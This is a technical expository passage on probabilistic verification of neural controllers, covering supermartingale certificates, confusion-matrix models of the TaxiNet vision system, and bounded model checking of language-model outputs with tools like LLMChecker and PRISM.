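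Another difficulty is that a trained policy determines only the agent's actions, and the model may leave other choices open, such as what another driver does. D'Argenio and colleagues note that many statistical tools implicitly make these choices uniformly at random. The resulting estimate applies to a driver who behaves that way and doesn't give a bound for the worst possible driver. Their own method uses simulation to evaluate many randomly selected strategies for making the choices. It can find a bad strategy, but it can't rule out a worse one in finite time.

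Sampling can also help with policies that have memory. A recurrent neural network carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from one step to the next, so its action depends on past inputs as well as the current one. The COOL-MC method described above assumes that the current state alone determines the action. Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, fix an input and ask what share of the possible hidden states leads to an undesired action. They prove that computing this share exactly is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula.

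Marzari and Marchesini estimate it by sampling instead. Most combinations of numbers can never occur as hidden states, so a test that drew them at random would mostly examine situations the agent never meets. To avoid this, they run the policy to collect real hidden states and train a classifier to recognise plausible ones. They then calculate how many samples they need for a chosen error and confidence. The result concerns one decision at one input, so it does not give the probability that a whole run ends in failure.

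## Neural controllers with a supermartingale certificate

Bacci and Parker's guarantees for continuous states covered at most 20 steps. Another proof method covers runs of any length. It involves finding a quantity that falls on average as the system runs, then using that fall to prove that the system reaches its goal. The method was developed for probabilistic programs, and *Automated Verification and Control of Infinite State Stochastic Systems* (Žikelić, 2023) applied it to both programs and neural-network controllers.

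### A random walk that ends

Suppose a robot is x metres from its dock on a slippery floor. Each move takes it one metre closer with probability 2/3 and one metre further away with probability 1/3. As a program, this is the loop

while x > 0 do (x := x − 1 [2/3] x := x + 1).

Each move lowers x by 1/3 on average, and x never goes below 0, so the expected total decrease can't exceed the starting distance. From 10 metres away, the robot therefore needs at most 30 moves on average. Since this number is finite, the loop ends with probability 1.

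A ranking supermartingale is a non-negative quantity whose expected next value is at least some fixed ε > 0 below its current value until the loop ends. If it starts at V, the expected number of steps is at most V/ε. Chakarov and Sankaranarayanan introduced ranking supermartingales in 2013.

This bound requires the fixed ε. If the robot is equally likely to move either way, it still reaches the dock with probability 1, but the expected number of moves is infinite. That loop has no ranking supermartingale, because one would imply that the expected number is finite.

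### Adding a staircase

Suppose the robot starts 2 metres from the dock, and a staircase is 7 metres from the dock. We want to prove that, with probability at least 95%, the robot reaches the dock without first falling down the stairs. This is a reach-avoid property.

Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, proposed a certificate for them, the reach-avoid supermartingale. For a required probability p, it is a continuous function V of the state that meets four conditions:

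- V is never negative.
- V is at most 1 in every starting state.
- V is at least 1/(1 − p) in every unsafe state.
- In every state outside the target where V is at most 1/(1 − p), the expected next value of V is at least ε lower than the present one.

For p = 0.95, the threshold for unsafe states is 20. The 95% guarantee can be proved by stopping each run when it reaches the target or when V reaches 20. Until then V falls by at least ε per step on average, so every run stops with probability 1, as in the random walk. The expected value of V at the stop is at most its starting value, which is at most 1. If q is the probability that V reaches 20, this expected value is also at least 20q, because V is at least 20 in the runs that reach 20 and never negative in the others. So 20q ≤ 1, and q is at most 5%. All other runs reach the target without passing through an unsafe state, because V is at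 least 20 in every unsafe state.

This argument uses Ville's inequality, which also implies that a gambler who starts with £1 and plays only fair or unfavourable games, without borrowing, has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20.

For the robot, V = x/2 equals 1 at the start and falls on average, but it is only 3.5 at the stairs, so it proves a success probability of just 71%. A steeper function does better. With V = 1.9^(x−2), each move multiplies V on average by

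(2/3)/1.9 + (1/3) × 1.9 ≈ 0.984,

so V still falls. At the stairs it is about 24.8, which is enough to certify 95%. The exact probability of success is 97.6%. V/20 is an upper bound on the probability of falling, much like the invariants used earlier to bound loops.

### Training the certificate

A real controller usually has a state made up of several continuous quantities, such as an angle and a speed, and guessing V is hopeless. Earlier methods searched for polynomials and required the dynamics to be polynomial too. Žikelić and colleagues instead train a second neural network as V. Their procedure alternates between a learner and a verifier:

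1. Train a controller by ordinary reinforcement learning, with a reward for reaching the target and a penalty for entering the unsafe region.
2. Lay a grid over the state space. Train V, and usually the controller as well, to satisfy the conditions at selected grid points.
3. Check whether V satisfies the conditions everywhere. If it does, stop and return the guarantee.
4. Otherwise, add the points where the check failed to the training set, make the grid finer and go back to training.

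The check must cover the infinitely many states between the grid points. The verifier uses interval arithmetic to bound V over each grid cell when checking the conditions on starting and unsafe states. It uses Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a function can change, to check that V decreases in expectation.

For example, suppose V changes by at most 10 per unit of distance, and the controller and the dynamics each have a Lipschitz constant of 1. If a state is within 0.001 of a grid point, the values of V at the two points differ by at most 0.01. The controller's actions differ by at most 0.001, so for the same noise the next states differ by at most 0.002, and the values of V at those next states differ by at most 0.02. If V falls by more than 0.03 on average from the grid point, it must also fall on average from the nearby state.

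The verifier also computes an upper bound on the average of V over the noise. It divides the possible noise values into cells and sums an upper bound on V for each cell, weighted by the cell's probability. The learner estimates this average from random samples, but a bad estimate can't produce a false guarantee because the verifier doesn't use it.

### Three small systems

Žikelić and colleagues tested the method on a linear system, an inverted pendulum and a robot avoiding two obstacles, each with a two-dimensional state. Both networks had two hidden layers of 128 units. The highest probabilities they certified within the three-hour limit were 93.3%, 92.1% and 90.4%. An adapted version of their earlier method, which trained a ranking supermartingale without considering safety, certified 83.4% for the linear system and 47.9% for the pendulum, and failed on the robot task.

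The linear system is an easy task. Both coordinates range from −1.5 to 1.5, the target is a square from −0.2 to 0.2, and every starting state is within 0.05 of it. According to the equations in the paper's appendix, pushing towards the target with a fifth of the maximum force reaches it in one step from every starting state, whatever the noise, so the best possible probability is 100%. The shortfall of 6.7 points therefore comes from the learned controller or from a loose certificate.

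In another experiment, Žikelić and colleagues started with poorly trained controllers. When they kept these fixed and trained only V, the search failed on all three systems. When they trained the controllers too, it certified probabilities of 96.7% for the linear system and 80.9% for the obstacle system, but still failed on the pendulum. The 96.7% is higher than the 93.3% they had obtained from a better starting controller, so the highest certified probability is not a reliable measure of a controller's quality.

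If the procedure starts from an already trained policy, the guarantee applies to the controller that the procedure produces, which may behave differently from the original policy. The guarantee covers the system's behavior only until the system first reaches the target.

### Higher probabilities

A probability of 93.3% allows one failure in 15 runs, which is far too many for most safety-critical uses. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) explains why higher probabilities are difficult to certify. For p = 0.999999, V must rise from at most 1 in the starting states to at least a million in the unsafe ones. A function that steep has a large Lipschitz constant, so the verifier needs a very fine grid.

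Badings and colleagues train the network to represent the logarithm of V rather than V, so its output only has to rise from 0 to 13.8. In the robot example, V rises by 11.7 over the last metre before the stairs, while its logarithm rises by a steady 0.64 per metre. The condition on the expected fall still applies to V itself, so the guarantee is the same. In an example with p = 0.9999, they show that the grid can be more than 60 times coarser in each dimension, which means at least 3,600 times fewer points for a two-dimensional state.

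They also compute tighter Lipschitz constants. The usual method multiplies the bounds for each layer together, as if the worst case in every layer could occur at once. For a small example network, this gives 10, while their method gives the true value, 4.

These are the highest probabilities they certified:

| System | Dimensions | Certified probability | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 2 | 99.9999% | 42 s |
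| Linear system, harder layout | 2 | 99.9999% | 175 s |
| Pendulum | 2 | 99.9999% | 137 s |
| Obstacle avoidance | 2 | 99.9999% | 137 s |
| Triple integrator | 3 | 99.9999% | 454 s |
| Planar robot | 3 | 99.99% | 400 s |

The times exclude the initial training of the controller. Each result required at least eight of ten attempts to succeed within 30 minutes. With the older kind of certificate and looser Lipschitz constants, Badings and colleagues could not certify 99.99% for any of these systems. In preliminary tests on a four-dimensional system, their method certified up to 99.99% within 90 minutes, but in only five of ten attempts.

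### Why the dimension matters so much

A grid with a spacing of 0.01 over a range of 3 units per dimension has 300 points in one dimension, 90,000 in two, 8.1 billion in four and more than 700 trillion in six. Halving the spacing multiplies the number of points by 4 in two dimensions and by 64 in six. Badings and colleagues refine the grid only where a check narrowly fails, which saves much computation, but the number of points still grows exponentially with the dimension. SMT solvers can check a certificate without a grid, but they do not scale to large networks.

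The grid has one dimension per state variable, regardless of how many weights the network has. A larger network does make each check slower, and its Lipschitz bound is often looser.

### When the model is wrong

To calculate the expected next value of V, the verifier needs the equations of the system and the probability distribution of the noise. It also needs a Lipschitz constant for the dynamics and a bounded state space.

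If the floor is more slippery than we assumed, the robot's certificate can fail even though the original proof contained no mistake, as with the rug in the vacuum cleaner's hall. Suppose each move takes the robot towards the dock with probability 0.6 instead of 2/3. A move then multiplies 1.9^(x−2) by about 1.08 on average, so V rises on average. The robot falls down the stairs with probability 7.8%, which is above the 5% limit.

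### What a failed search means

If the procedure runs out of time, it returns "unknown". The controller may be unsafe, the grid may have been too coarse, or training may not have found a suitable V. The verifier's counterexamples are states where the proposed V breaks a condition, and the controller may still handle those states well. By contrast, the predicate-abstraction method of Vinzent and colleagues can establish that a policy is unsafe.

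Experiments by Badings and colleagues show that whether a controller passes can depend on how the search is set up. They started from controllers trained with four standard reinforcement-learning algorithms and tried two settings of the learner. All groups of pendulum controllers passed with the first setting, but several failed with the second. For obstacle avoidance, two groups failed with the first setting and passed with the second. A failure is therefore weak evidence against a controller unless engineers have tried several settings.

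### Unknown dynamics and larger systems

When the exact dynamics are unknown, recorded trajectories can partly replace the equations. *Data-Driven Certificate Synthesis* (2025) presents a method that trains a neural certificate on past trajectories and bounds the probability that it is valid for a new one. The bound assumes that new trajectories come from the same distribution as the recorded ones.

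A system can also change after certification. *VeRecycle* (2025) addresses how much of the guarantee engineers can then reclaim. Reclaiming part of it is plausible because the condition on the expected fall concerns one state and its possible successors at a time. If the floor becomes slippery in only one part of the corridor, the condition can fail only there. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) concerns checks made while the system runs.

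*Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) trains the controller and certificate together for systems in which the noise acts continuously rather than in steps. The guaranteed probability is 1 − 1/β, so β = 20 again gives 95%. *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (2026) returns to polynomials, using them for both the controller and a certificate that can change over time.

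Reinforcement learning may already produce a suitable candidate for V, because temporal-difference learning and many other algorithms estimate the value of each state. Suppose a robot's moves always succeed, it receives a reward of 1 per step once it is in its dock, and the discount factor is 0.9. The value is 10 at the dock, 9 one step away and 8.1 two steps away. Subtracting these values from 10 gives 0, 1 and 1.9, a quantity that falls as the robot approaches. In *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) prove that this construction works for a broad class of properties, including some about infinite runs, such as returning to the dock again and again.

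The theorem by Abate and colleagues requires the policy to satisfy the property with probability 1, so it would not produce a 95% certificate for the robot near the stairs. The theorem applies to continuous states, but they tested it only on a finite grid world, where they could calculate the values by solving equations and confirm the results with PRISM. A neural network would only approximate the values, so a verifier would still have to check the conditions.

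For larger systems, *Safety verification of discrete-time stochastic systems* (Mathiesen, 2026) replaces the neural network with a function that is constant on each of many regions. Linear programming or gradient descent can then find the constants. Mathiesen tested these functions on systems with up to eight dimensions, including models of quadcopters. The functions certify that a system stays safe but not that it reaches a target. He also developed a method that uses data when the dynamics are partly unknown. He still describes the use of formal verification on real systems as severely limited, because existing methods either scale poorly or give loose bounds.

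## A controller that sees through a camera

The controllers in the last section received numbers such as a position and a speed. Many robots receive images instead, and a neural network must estimate the position from them. To verify that network, an engineer would need a specification such as "if the image shows a runway whose centre line is two metres to the left, the output is 2". But nobody can formally define which arrays of pixels show such a runway. Existing tools can prove that a slight change to one photograph barely changes the output, but they cannot prove that the output was right. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) still lists verifying vision-based perception as a particular focus for the coming years.

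Engineers usually measure how often the network is wrong by running it on photographs for which they know the true state. They count the results in a confusion matrix, a table with a row for each true state and a column for each estimate. Dividing each count by its row total gives a probability. These probabilities replace both the camera and the network in a model of the whole system, which an ordinary probabilistic model checker can analyse. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) uses confusion matrices in this way.

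### An aircraft on a taxiway

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu et al., 2023) applies the method to an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. Its 24-layer perception network, TaxiNet, takes a colour image of 360 × 200 pixels and estimates the plane's distance from the centre line and its heading. On average, these estimates are wrong by 1.2 metres and 7.9 degrees. A controller steers the plane using them.

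To get a finite model, Păsăreanu and colleagues sorted the distances into five classes and the headings into three. Boeing supplied 11,108 images with known positions. These are the counts for the heading:

| True heading | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 |

If the plane is heading right, the model draws the estimate "right" with probability 1,017/1,972 = 0.516, "straight" with probability 0.377 and "left" with probability 0.107. The controller then uses that estimate to set the steering command, and a simple model of the aircraft gives the next state. Repeating these steps produces a Markov chain. Its size depends on the number of classes and, as with COOL-MC, not on the number of weights.

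Păsăreanu and colleagues used PRISM to compute two probabilities for a plane that starts on the centre line and heads straight:

- P=? [ F |distance| > 8 m ], the probability that it leaves the taxiway.
- P=? [ F |heading| > 35° ], the probability that it turns too far to manoeuvre easily.

They limited the run to N steps. A short run is reasonable because a separate planner sets waypoints and the controller only steers from one to the next. For N = 4, the published PRISM code gives a probability of about 0.9% for leaving the taxiway and 1.7% for turning too far. Even for 30 steps, PRISM took less than a tenth of a second.

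The probabilities in the table are estimates from a sample. To account for this, Păsăreanu and colleagues used the tool FACT, which turns the counts into a confidence interval for the final result. At confidence levels from 95% to 99%, the intervals reached at most about 4% for leaving the taxiway and 6% for turning too far. This calculation was much slower, and they could not get beyond four steps in two hours.

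They also left out transitions that never occurred in the data. For example, the network never read "left" as "right" in 2,101 images. With 95% confidence, this rules out only error rates above about 0.14%, so treating the rate as exactly zero makes the result slightly too optimistic.

### Rejecting doubtful images

Păsăreanu and colleagues also modelled a run-time guard, a check meant to catch bad estimates while the system is running. Its rules, which they extracted from the network, link certain internal values to errors of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. One rule uses the values of seven of the network's units. When an image matches a rule, the system discards it and takes another. After a set number of rejections in a row, it stops and hands control to a fail-safe mechanism, such as the pilot.

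The guard accepted 9,125 of the 11,108 images, or 82.1%. The researchers built a new confusion matrix from the accepted images and reran the analysis. For four steps, the published code now gives a probability of about 0.4% for leaving the taxiway and 0.8% for turning too far, less than half the earlier values.

They described the analysis as "average-case" rather than worst-case. Boeing was more interested in the trends than in the exact probabilities. The confusion matrices alone showed where the network was weak, and Boeing began to retrain it. The probabilities depend on the assumptions that the test images are independent samples and that the distribution of images in use stays the same.

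### A guarantee inside a test

A table measured at one airport may be wrong at another. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, proposed a method that tests for this:

1. Collect estimates in every state of the original environment and compute a confidence interval for each error probability. The result is an interval MDP.
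2. Use a model checker to find the lowest probability of success that the intervals allow. Call it 1 − β.
3. Collect data in the new environment and compute the probability, 1 − γ, that its true error rates lie within the intervals.

The guarantee is that, with confidence 1 − γ, the system succeeds in the new environment with probability at least 1 − β. Wider intervals are more likely to contain the new error rates, but they also allow a worse worst case, so raising the confidence usually lowers the guaranteed probability of success.

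The third step uses Bayesian updating. For each state, the program starts with a uniform prior over all possible rows of the table and updates it with the new counts. It then draws many rows from the posterior and calculates what share of them fit inside the intervals.

In the first case study, a simulated agent starts at (0, 0) and has 100 steps to get within 2 units of (10, 10) without hitting a wall. The simulation adds random noise to the agent's estimate of the target's position instead of using a camera. Peper and colleagues divided the area into 576 squares and collected 200 estimates in each. Using 95% confidence intervals, PRISM computed a lower bound of 0.69 on the probability of success from (0, 0) and 0.84 from (7.5, 7.5).

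These bounds are loose, since the agent succeeded in every run across four sets of 1,000 simulations. They also depend heavily on the size of the grid squares. In a separate experiment, the bound was 0.036 with squares 1 unit wide and 0.9998 with squares 0.5 units wide. The 0.9998 does not match the main results, where squares of the same size gave bounds of 0.69 to 0.84.

The test for a changed environment worked well on clear cases. Without a change, 1 − γ was between 0.65 and 0.78. When Peper and colleagues shifted the agent's estimates by 2.45 units or more, its success rate fell to 50% or lower, and 1 − γ was 0 in all ten cases. They excluded smaller shifts because they could not establish whether the original model still applied, so the experiment does not show how well the test detects smaller shifts.

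The second case study, the mountain-car problem, does use images. A weak car has to rock back and forth in a valley to build up enough speed to climb out. A network estimates the car's position from a noisy picture, while the controller receives the exact speed. Peper and colleagues used 1,008 cells with 100 pictures each, and proved that from each of two starting states, the car reaches the top within 200 steps with probability at least 0.9991.

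In both of those states, however, the car is already near the top and moving quickly towards it. Under the standard equations for this problem, it arrives within four steps even at full reverse throttle. The result would therefore hold even for a controller with no camera, so it is little evidence that the method can certify a controller that depends on one.

Peper and colleagues calculate 1 − γ for each state and report the median, because the minimum would depend too much on states with little new data. The median is a useful score for detecting a change, but it is not the confidence level of the nested guarantee, which requires the error rates in every state to fit. If two states each fit with probability 0.78, both fit with probability only 0.61, and for hundreds of such states the probability is close to 0. The intervals in the first step have a similar problem, since they allow for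 the number of possible estimates in a state but not for the number of states.

### Three wrong readings in a row

Both studies assume that each reading is independent of earlier ones given the current state. Suppose a reading is wrong with probability 0.02 and the controller fails only after three wrong readings in a row. If errors are independent, the probability that three particular readings are all wrong is 0.02³ = 0.000008. If a wrong reading is followed by another with probability 0.9, the probability is 0.02 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.0162, about 2,000 times as high.

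The two cameras can have the same confusion matrix. The second is also wrong 2% of the time overall if a correct reading is followed by a wrong one with probability about 0.002. A model checker that receives only the matrix therefore gives the same answer for both. The test by Peper and colleagues would not distinguish them either, because it counts the estimates in each state and ignores their order.

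Repeated errors are likely in practice because successive camera images look almost the same. In a scenario from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a car's tracking software loses a stopped car ahead after nine missed detections in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. With a miss rate of 2%, the probability of fourteen misses in a row is about 10⁻²⁴ if the misses are independent, but 0.5% if each miss is followed by another with probability 0.9.

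Simulations in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) showed the same effect. The length of the gaps in detection affected collisions much more than the overall detection rate did, and a car with a low detection rate could still avoid a collision if the gaps were short. For this reason, *The missing link* (2021) bases its safety case for a perception system on sequences of errors. In one example, rain or snow causes several wrong position readings in a row, so the car misjudges the speed of oncoming traffic and turns left in front of it.

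TaxiNet's guard has the same weakness. In the model, every new image has a 17.9% chance of rejection regardless of earlier rejections, so the probability of ten rejections in a row is about 3 in 100 million. But if low sun spoiled the first image, it will probably spoil the next one too. If each rejection had a 90% chance of being followed by another, the probability of ten in a row would be 6.9%, and the pilot would have to take over often.

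### Separate tables for light and dark

If errors repeat because they share a cause, engineers can include that cause in the model's state. *PEM* (2023) lists several possible causes, including distance, the object's size and whether something blocks the view. Watson, Alur and colleagues did this for TaxiNet in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) by dividing Boeing's images into bright and dark ones. The network classified the heading correctly in 91% of the bright images but only 54% of the dark ones.

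They then computed the probability of straying too far from the centre line within 40 steps, for a plane with at least a 90% chance of starting on the line and heading straight:

| Lighting | Highest probability of error |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright for 20 steps, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark for 20 steps, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| Drawn again at random at every step | 30.7% |

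The last row uses a single table for all images, as in the original study. Using one table overstates the system's danger tenfold in good light and greatly understates it in the dark.

Lighting can change in an unpredictable order, so Watson and colleagues also proved a rule that covers every order. Suppose a condition on the plane's likely position holds at the start of a block of steps, and every kind of block preserves that condition and causes an error with probability at most ε. Then k blocks cause an error with probability at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. The condition works like a loop invariant, and Watson and colleagues note that part of their analysis is a special case of the weakest-precondition calculation.

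Their worked example contains a slip. A block causes an error with probability 0.2 from one state and 0.1 from the other, and the condition is that neither state has probability above 0.7. They give ε as 0.15, but the condition allows it to be as high as 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.17. The correct bound for four blocks is therefore 53%, not 48%.

Separate tables help only with causes of error that someone has thought of and photographed. Errors may still repeat from one dark image to the next, for example while the plane crosses one long shadow.

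### Memory, intervals and monitors

When the cause is unknown, the model can store earlier readings instead. In the two-camera example, adding one bit that records whether the last reading was wrong is enough to give the correct 0.0162. Engineers need video from real runs to measure how often errors repeat, because separate photographs contain no information about order.

A longer memory soon requires too much data. TaxiNet's model has 15 combinations of distance and heading. A table with one row for each combination of the true state and the last three estimates would have 15⁴ = 50,625 rows, more than four times the number of images Boeing supplied.

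Another option is to use intervals. In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025), Lee, Ruchkin and their colleagues construct interval MDPs that are provably conservative with high probability, and apply them to emergency braking. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) takes a related approach. It uses conformal prediction, which calculates from past errors a limit that the next error will stay below with a chosen probability. In this paper, the limit depends on the state.

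An interval accounts for repeated errors only if it contains the error rate after every possible history. If a network makes 200 errors on 10,000 test images, the 95% confidence interval for its error rate is about 0.017 to 0.023. At the upper end, three errors in a row have a probability of 0.000012, far below the 0.0162 that results when an error repeats with probability 0.9. To cover that case, the interval would have to extend to 0.9, and the bound for three errors would rise to 0.9³ = 0.73, which is correct but too high to be useful.

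The remaining option is to monitor the system in use, since the test by Peper and colleagues takes place before deployment and cannot detect fog that arrives a week later. The plane needs the camera because its true position on the taxiway is not otherwise available, so a monitor has to rely on indirect signs such as the internal values that TaxiNet's guard checks. Even if the true position were available, monitoring would take time. Telling an error rate of 4% from one of 2%, with a 5% chance of a mistake either way, requires roughly 760 independent readings, and more if the errors cluster.

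## Language models checked as Markov chains

A language model computes its own transition probabilities, whereas engineers had to estimate those for the aircraft and its camera from photographs. The model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software that runs the model then draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

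A language model that generates text one token at a time is a Markov chain if we take the whole text so far as the state, because the next token depends only on that text. Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) prove this for any such model in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*. The chain is finite because a model can read only a limited number of tokens, called its context window, and the oldest token drops out when the window is full. A vocabulary of two tokens and a window of three give 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states, and Zekri and colleagues computed every transition probability for a small network of this size. They estimate that GPT-3 has about 10^9632 possible transitions.

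Even short outputs allow too many possible texts to list individually. With only three possible tokens at each of 20 positions, there are 3²⁰ texts, or about 3.5 billion. Real vocabularies have tens of thousands of tokens, and a vocabulary of 32,000 gives 33 trillion texts in just three positions. PRISM could store Herman's ring compactly because all its processes followed one rule, but no such rule relates the next-token probabilities after one sentence to those after another.

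### Keeping the likely tokens

Most of those texts are very improbable, so one can try leaving them out. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) do this with a tool called LLMChecker in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*. On 153 prompts, they found that the three most likely tokens from Google's Gemma models together accounted for more than 90% of the probability on average.

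The user sets a probability threshold α and a maximum number of tokens k. At each step, LLMChecker selects tokens from most to least probable until their probabilities add up to at least α or it has selected k tokens. It assigns the remaining probability to a terminal state, where the run ends.

Suppose a model continues "The exam was" with "easy" (probability 0.6), "hard" (0.3) or one of thousands of other tokens (0.1 in total). With α = 0.9, LLMChecker keeps "easy" and "hard". A separate program gives each text a whole-number label, such as a sentiment score from −100 to 100. Slightly simplified, the first step in PRISM's language could look like this:

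`[] id=0 -> 0.6:(id'=1)&(mood'=70) + 0.3:(id'=2)&(mood'=-40) + 0.1:(id'=3)&(mood'=0);`

State 3 is the terminal state, and its label is only a placeholder. The PRISM model contains only the step number, the labels and an identification number that distinguishes texts with the same label, not the texts themselves. LLMChecker then expands "The exam was easy" and "The exam was hard" in the same way, and continues until the texts reach a chosen length. Finally, Storm evaluates a PCTL property such as P=? [ F mood ≤ −30 ], the probability that the text has a clearly negative score at some point.

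The chain is a tree because a text only gets longer. Storm therefore only has to multiply the probabilities along each branch and add up the results, whereas the ring required it to solve simultaneous equations.

### What the missing tokens cost

After one step of the example, Storm returns 0.3, the probability of "hard". The true value lies between 0.3 and 0.4, because the tokens that LLMChecker left out might include negative ones such as "awful" and "brutal". It would be 0.4 if all the omitted tokens were negative.

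The gap widens over several steps. If the program keeps at least 99% of the probability at each step, it still has at least 0.99²⁰ = 0.818 of the total after 20 steps, so up to 18.2% may be missing. If the remaining texts that have the property have a total probability of p, the true probability can be anywhere from p to p + 0.182.

A small p is therefore no evidence of safety. To prove that a violation has probability at most 5% within 20 tokens, the program would have to keep about 99.75% of the probability at every step, even if it found no violation. The lower end of the range is more useful, because if p is 0.3, the model violates the property at least 30% of the time, whatever is in the missing part.

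Gross and colleagues kept much less than 99%. The last column of this table is the highest true probability compatible with each result, calculated from α and the number of tokens:

| Model | Property | Tokens | α | States | Result | Could be as high as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | text leans male | 5 | 0.8 | 255,085 | 3.65% | 71% |
| Mistral-7B | text leans female | 5 | 0.8 | 260,351 | 0.30% | 68% |
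| Gemma-7B | close copy of a novel's opening | 5 | 0.9 | 1,823 | 33% | 74% |
| Gemma-2B | close copy of a novel's opening | 5 | 0.9 | 1,843 | 6% | 47% |
| Llama-2-7B | positive sentiment | 4 | 0.9 | 690 | 1% | 35% |
| Gemma-2B | easy to read throughout | 10 | 0.6 | 3,906 | 1.58% | 100% |

These figures assume that the cap k never took effect. Where it did, more may be missing. The actual loss may well be smaller, though. Storm could have calculated it exactly as the probability of reaching a terminal state for left-out tokens, but Gross and colleagues did not report that number.

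They concluded from results like those for Mistral that four of the models were biased towards men. This is plausible, since the most likely continuations of "The player won because" mentioned men more often, but the ranges of 3.65% to 71% and 0.30% to 68% overlap almost completely. The comparison between the two Gemma models has the same weakness. The finding that Gemma-7B closely copies the opening of *Lolita* at least 33% of the time is solid.

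A result of zero can also be uninformative. Gemma-7B and BERT, an older model, scored 0 for both male and female terms because neither produced any useful text after that prompt.

In one comparison using two-token outputs from Gemma-2B, raising the cap from 9 tokens to 32,000 increased the number of states from 499 to 9,637 and changed the result from 0.4% to 0.5%. Because α was still 0.9, up to 19% of the probability was missing from the larger chain too, so the comparison doesn't show that the omitted tokens have little effect.

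### Whether to rescale

LLMChecker doesn't renormalise the probabilities of the tokens it keeps. Gross and colleagues considered renormalising them but decided against it, to stay close to what the language model computes. Leaving the probabilities unchanged makes their results valid lower bounds.

Rescaling the example would change 0.6 and 0.3 to 2/3 and 1/3. The true probability is 0.3 if none of the other tokens is negative and 0.4 if all of them are, so a rescaled result such as 1/3 is neither a lower nor an upper bound for the original model.

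The rescaled chain can still be exact for programs that use top-k decoding, provided the analysis uses the same k and leaves nothing else out. Many programs generate text this way, keeping only the k most likely tokens at each step, rescaling their probabilities and drawing from them. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) uses top-k decoding with k = 40. A probability computed for a language model is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the software draws tokens.

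### A planner with a perfect test score

*Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb, 2026) reports the missing probability along with each result. Its main example is a tiny version of GPT-2 that plans how to manufacture a part. The model takes a description with six features, such as surface finish and batch size, and outputs a sequence of operations such as milling, drilling and grinding. It has a vocabulary of 53 tokens and only 7,840 possible inputs.

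The model's developers released eight versions, trained on between 1% and 70% of the data. Every version trained on at least 15% got all its test examples right. This score came from greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token and so produces one fixed answer per input. A program that draws tokens at random can produce other answers, which the score does not measure.

Spieker and colleagues built a Markov chain for each test input, 37,554 in all. They kept every token with a probability of at least 0.5%, dropped any text whose total probability fell below 1 in 10,000, and stopped at 20 tokens. PRISM then computed the probability of reaching a complete plan. They prove that, for any property of complete plans, the true probability lies between PRISM's result and that result plus the total probability of everything they dropped.

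| Share of data used in training | Test accuracy | Complete plans found | Dropped as improbable | Inputs shown to be correctly ordered at least 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 47.8% | 12.8% | 86.3% | 0% |
| 10% | 99.7% | 84.5% | 15.5% | 25.2% |
| 15% | 100% | 90.7% | 9.3% | 57.6% |
| 30% | 100% | 94.9% | 5.1% | 97.1% |
| 70% | 100% | 97.4% | 2.6% | 100% |

The last column gives the share of inputs that meet a manufacturing rule with a probability of at least 90%. The rule is that a plan should start with one operation that gives the part its shape, continue with any operations that remove material, and end with any finishing operations. The reported share is one point on what Spieker and colleagues call a coverage curve, which shows how the share changes with the chosen probability. The true share is at least as high as the reported one, because each input's probability is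 a lower bound.

The 9.3% for the 15% version is the probability of texts that the program abandoned before they were complete. From the 10% version onwards, no plan in the chains broke the ordering rule, so the experiment doesn't show that the perfect score concealed bad plans. Because the abandoned texts are incomplete, the average probability of a wrongly ordered plan could be anything from 0 to 9.3%, and the share of inputs that meet the rule anything from 57.6% to 100%. The curve rises with more training mainly because the probability becomes concentrated on fewer plans.

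The only reported violations are in the 1% version, which got fewer than half of its test examples right. In that version, plans that break the rule account for only 0.3% of the probability of complete plans. For the worst input, the most likely violation starts with five-axis grinding, a finishing operation, and has a probability of 0.35%. Greedy decoding would never produce this plan, but the analysis prints it in full, so an engineer can see what went wrong.

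Spieker and colleagues lowered the thresholds to 0.01% per token and one in a million per text, but this only reduced the missing 2.6% for the 70% version to about 1.9%. They attribute the remaining loss to valid alternative plans that are each very improbable. That may be true, but they did not follow those texts to the end, so they can't know that the plans are valid. Either way, small losses add up, since dropping 0.2% at each of 13 steps is enough to lose 2.6%.

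They also tried restoring the most probable of the dropped branches, much as Vinzent and colleagues refined their coarse models only where it mattered. Five rounds of this reduced the median loss from 4.8% to 3.5% for the 30% version, but only from 92.9% to 91.9% for the 1% version.

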